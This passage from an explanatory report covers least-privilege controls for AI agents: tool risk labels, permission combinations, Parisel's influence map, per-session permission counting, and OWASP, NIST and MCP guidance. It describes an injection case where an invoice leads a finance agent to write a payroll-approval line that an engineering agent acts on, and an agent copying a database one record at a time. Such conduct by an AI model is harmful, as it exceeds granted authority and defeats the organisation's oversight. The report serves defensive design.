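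Having a language model write the rules removes the need for expertise but introduces the model's mistakes. MiniScope avoids both problems by using scopes that the services already define, but it depends on the quality of those scopes. Slack has 84 scopes for 247 operations, while Google's storage service has five for 81.

Risk-aware gating needs a label for every tool. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Each company uses only a tiny fraction of these, so it can realistically label its own, but an agent that discovers new tools as it works will soon find an unlabeled one. The safe default is to hide that tool from the agent until someone has examined it.

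Developers often settle for simpler measures. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that they commonly give each tool a clear purpose and scope, so that the agent has fewer ambiguous options. Of the 35 participants, 14 had added checks on whether agents completed their tasks correctly, often using another model, but such checks come too late to prevent a deletion.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

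Permissions that are harmless individually can allow harm when combined. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because reviewers examine permissions one at a time while agents combine them. Suppose a finance agent writes reports to a shared folder, and an engineering agent reads that folder and can approve access requests. Neither agent can give itself access to the payroll. But if a stranger uses an invoice to get the finance agent to write "approve the pending payroll request" in a report, the engineering agent may approve the request.

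Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence each other. Two agents are connected if they can communicate, or if one can write something the other reads. The map keeps a connection only if the agents' permissions reach far enough across the organization. For two resources, the distance is

*distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)*

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. If that unit is the whole company, *D* is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. If it is a single department, *D* is 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.4, the map would show connections between departments and ignore those within one. Reviewers would then look for groups of agents that can jointly do something no single agent should.

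The map shows possible paths, including many that no agent would take. Parisel illustrates it with an example rather than a test in a real company. The map is still a sensible way to choose where to put an approval gate. In the payroll case, the gate belongs between the report and the access decision.

Forbidding particular combinations of permissions is more direct. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a limit on each role's permissions, a program that classifies the current task, and a list of permissions that no agent may hold together. Parkinson and colleagues go further and count every permission the agent has held since the session began. An agent that has read private data still has the data after losing permission to read it, so the issuer continues to count that permission.

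Barring an agent from reading private data, reading text from strangers and publishing in the same session also blocks legitimate work. A developer may want an agent to move private code into a public project, which requires all three. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the same things again. Either the owner has to approve the publication, or a trusted process has to clean the code before a separate session publishes it.

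Repeated small actions are harder to limit. An agent that may read one customer's record at a time can eventually copy the whole database without breaking any rule on individual calls. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting these accumulated effects as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement at the moment of the call. A cap on the total number of records helps when one gateway sees every request, but it fails if agents use separate gateways that don't share a count.

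### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. OWASP attributes the problem to tools with too many functions, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval. Its recommendations include giving agents only the tools they need, asking a person to approve high-impact actions, and checking authorization in the target system instead of leaving the decision to the model. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) mentions OWASP's separate list for agents, the Agentic AI Top 10, among the efforts toward a standard security framework. No law requires companies to follow either list.

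NIST's main catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes both least privilege and separation of duties. The least privilege control covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits AI agents well even though the wording predates them. US federal agencies must apply the catalog's controls to their systems, with more controls where a failure would do more harm. Private companies can use the catalog voluntarily, and a contract can require a supplier to follow it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

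The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. A company can still connect its agents without following this recommendation.

A regulator can also impose duties on a single company, as the FTC did with Twitter.
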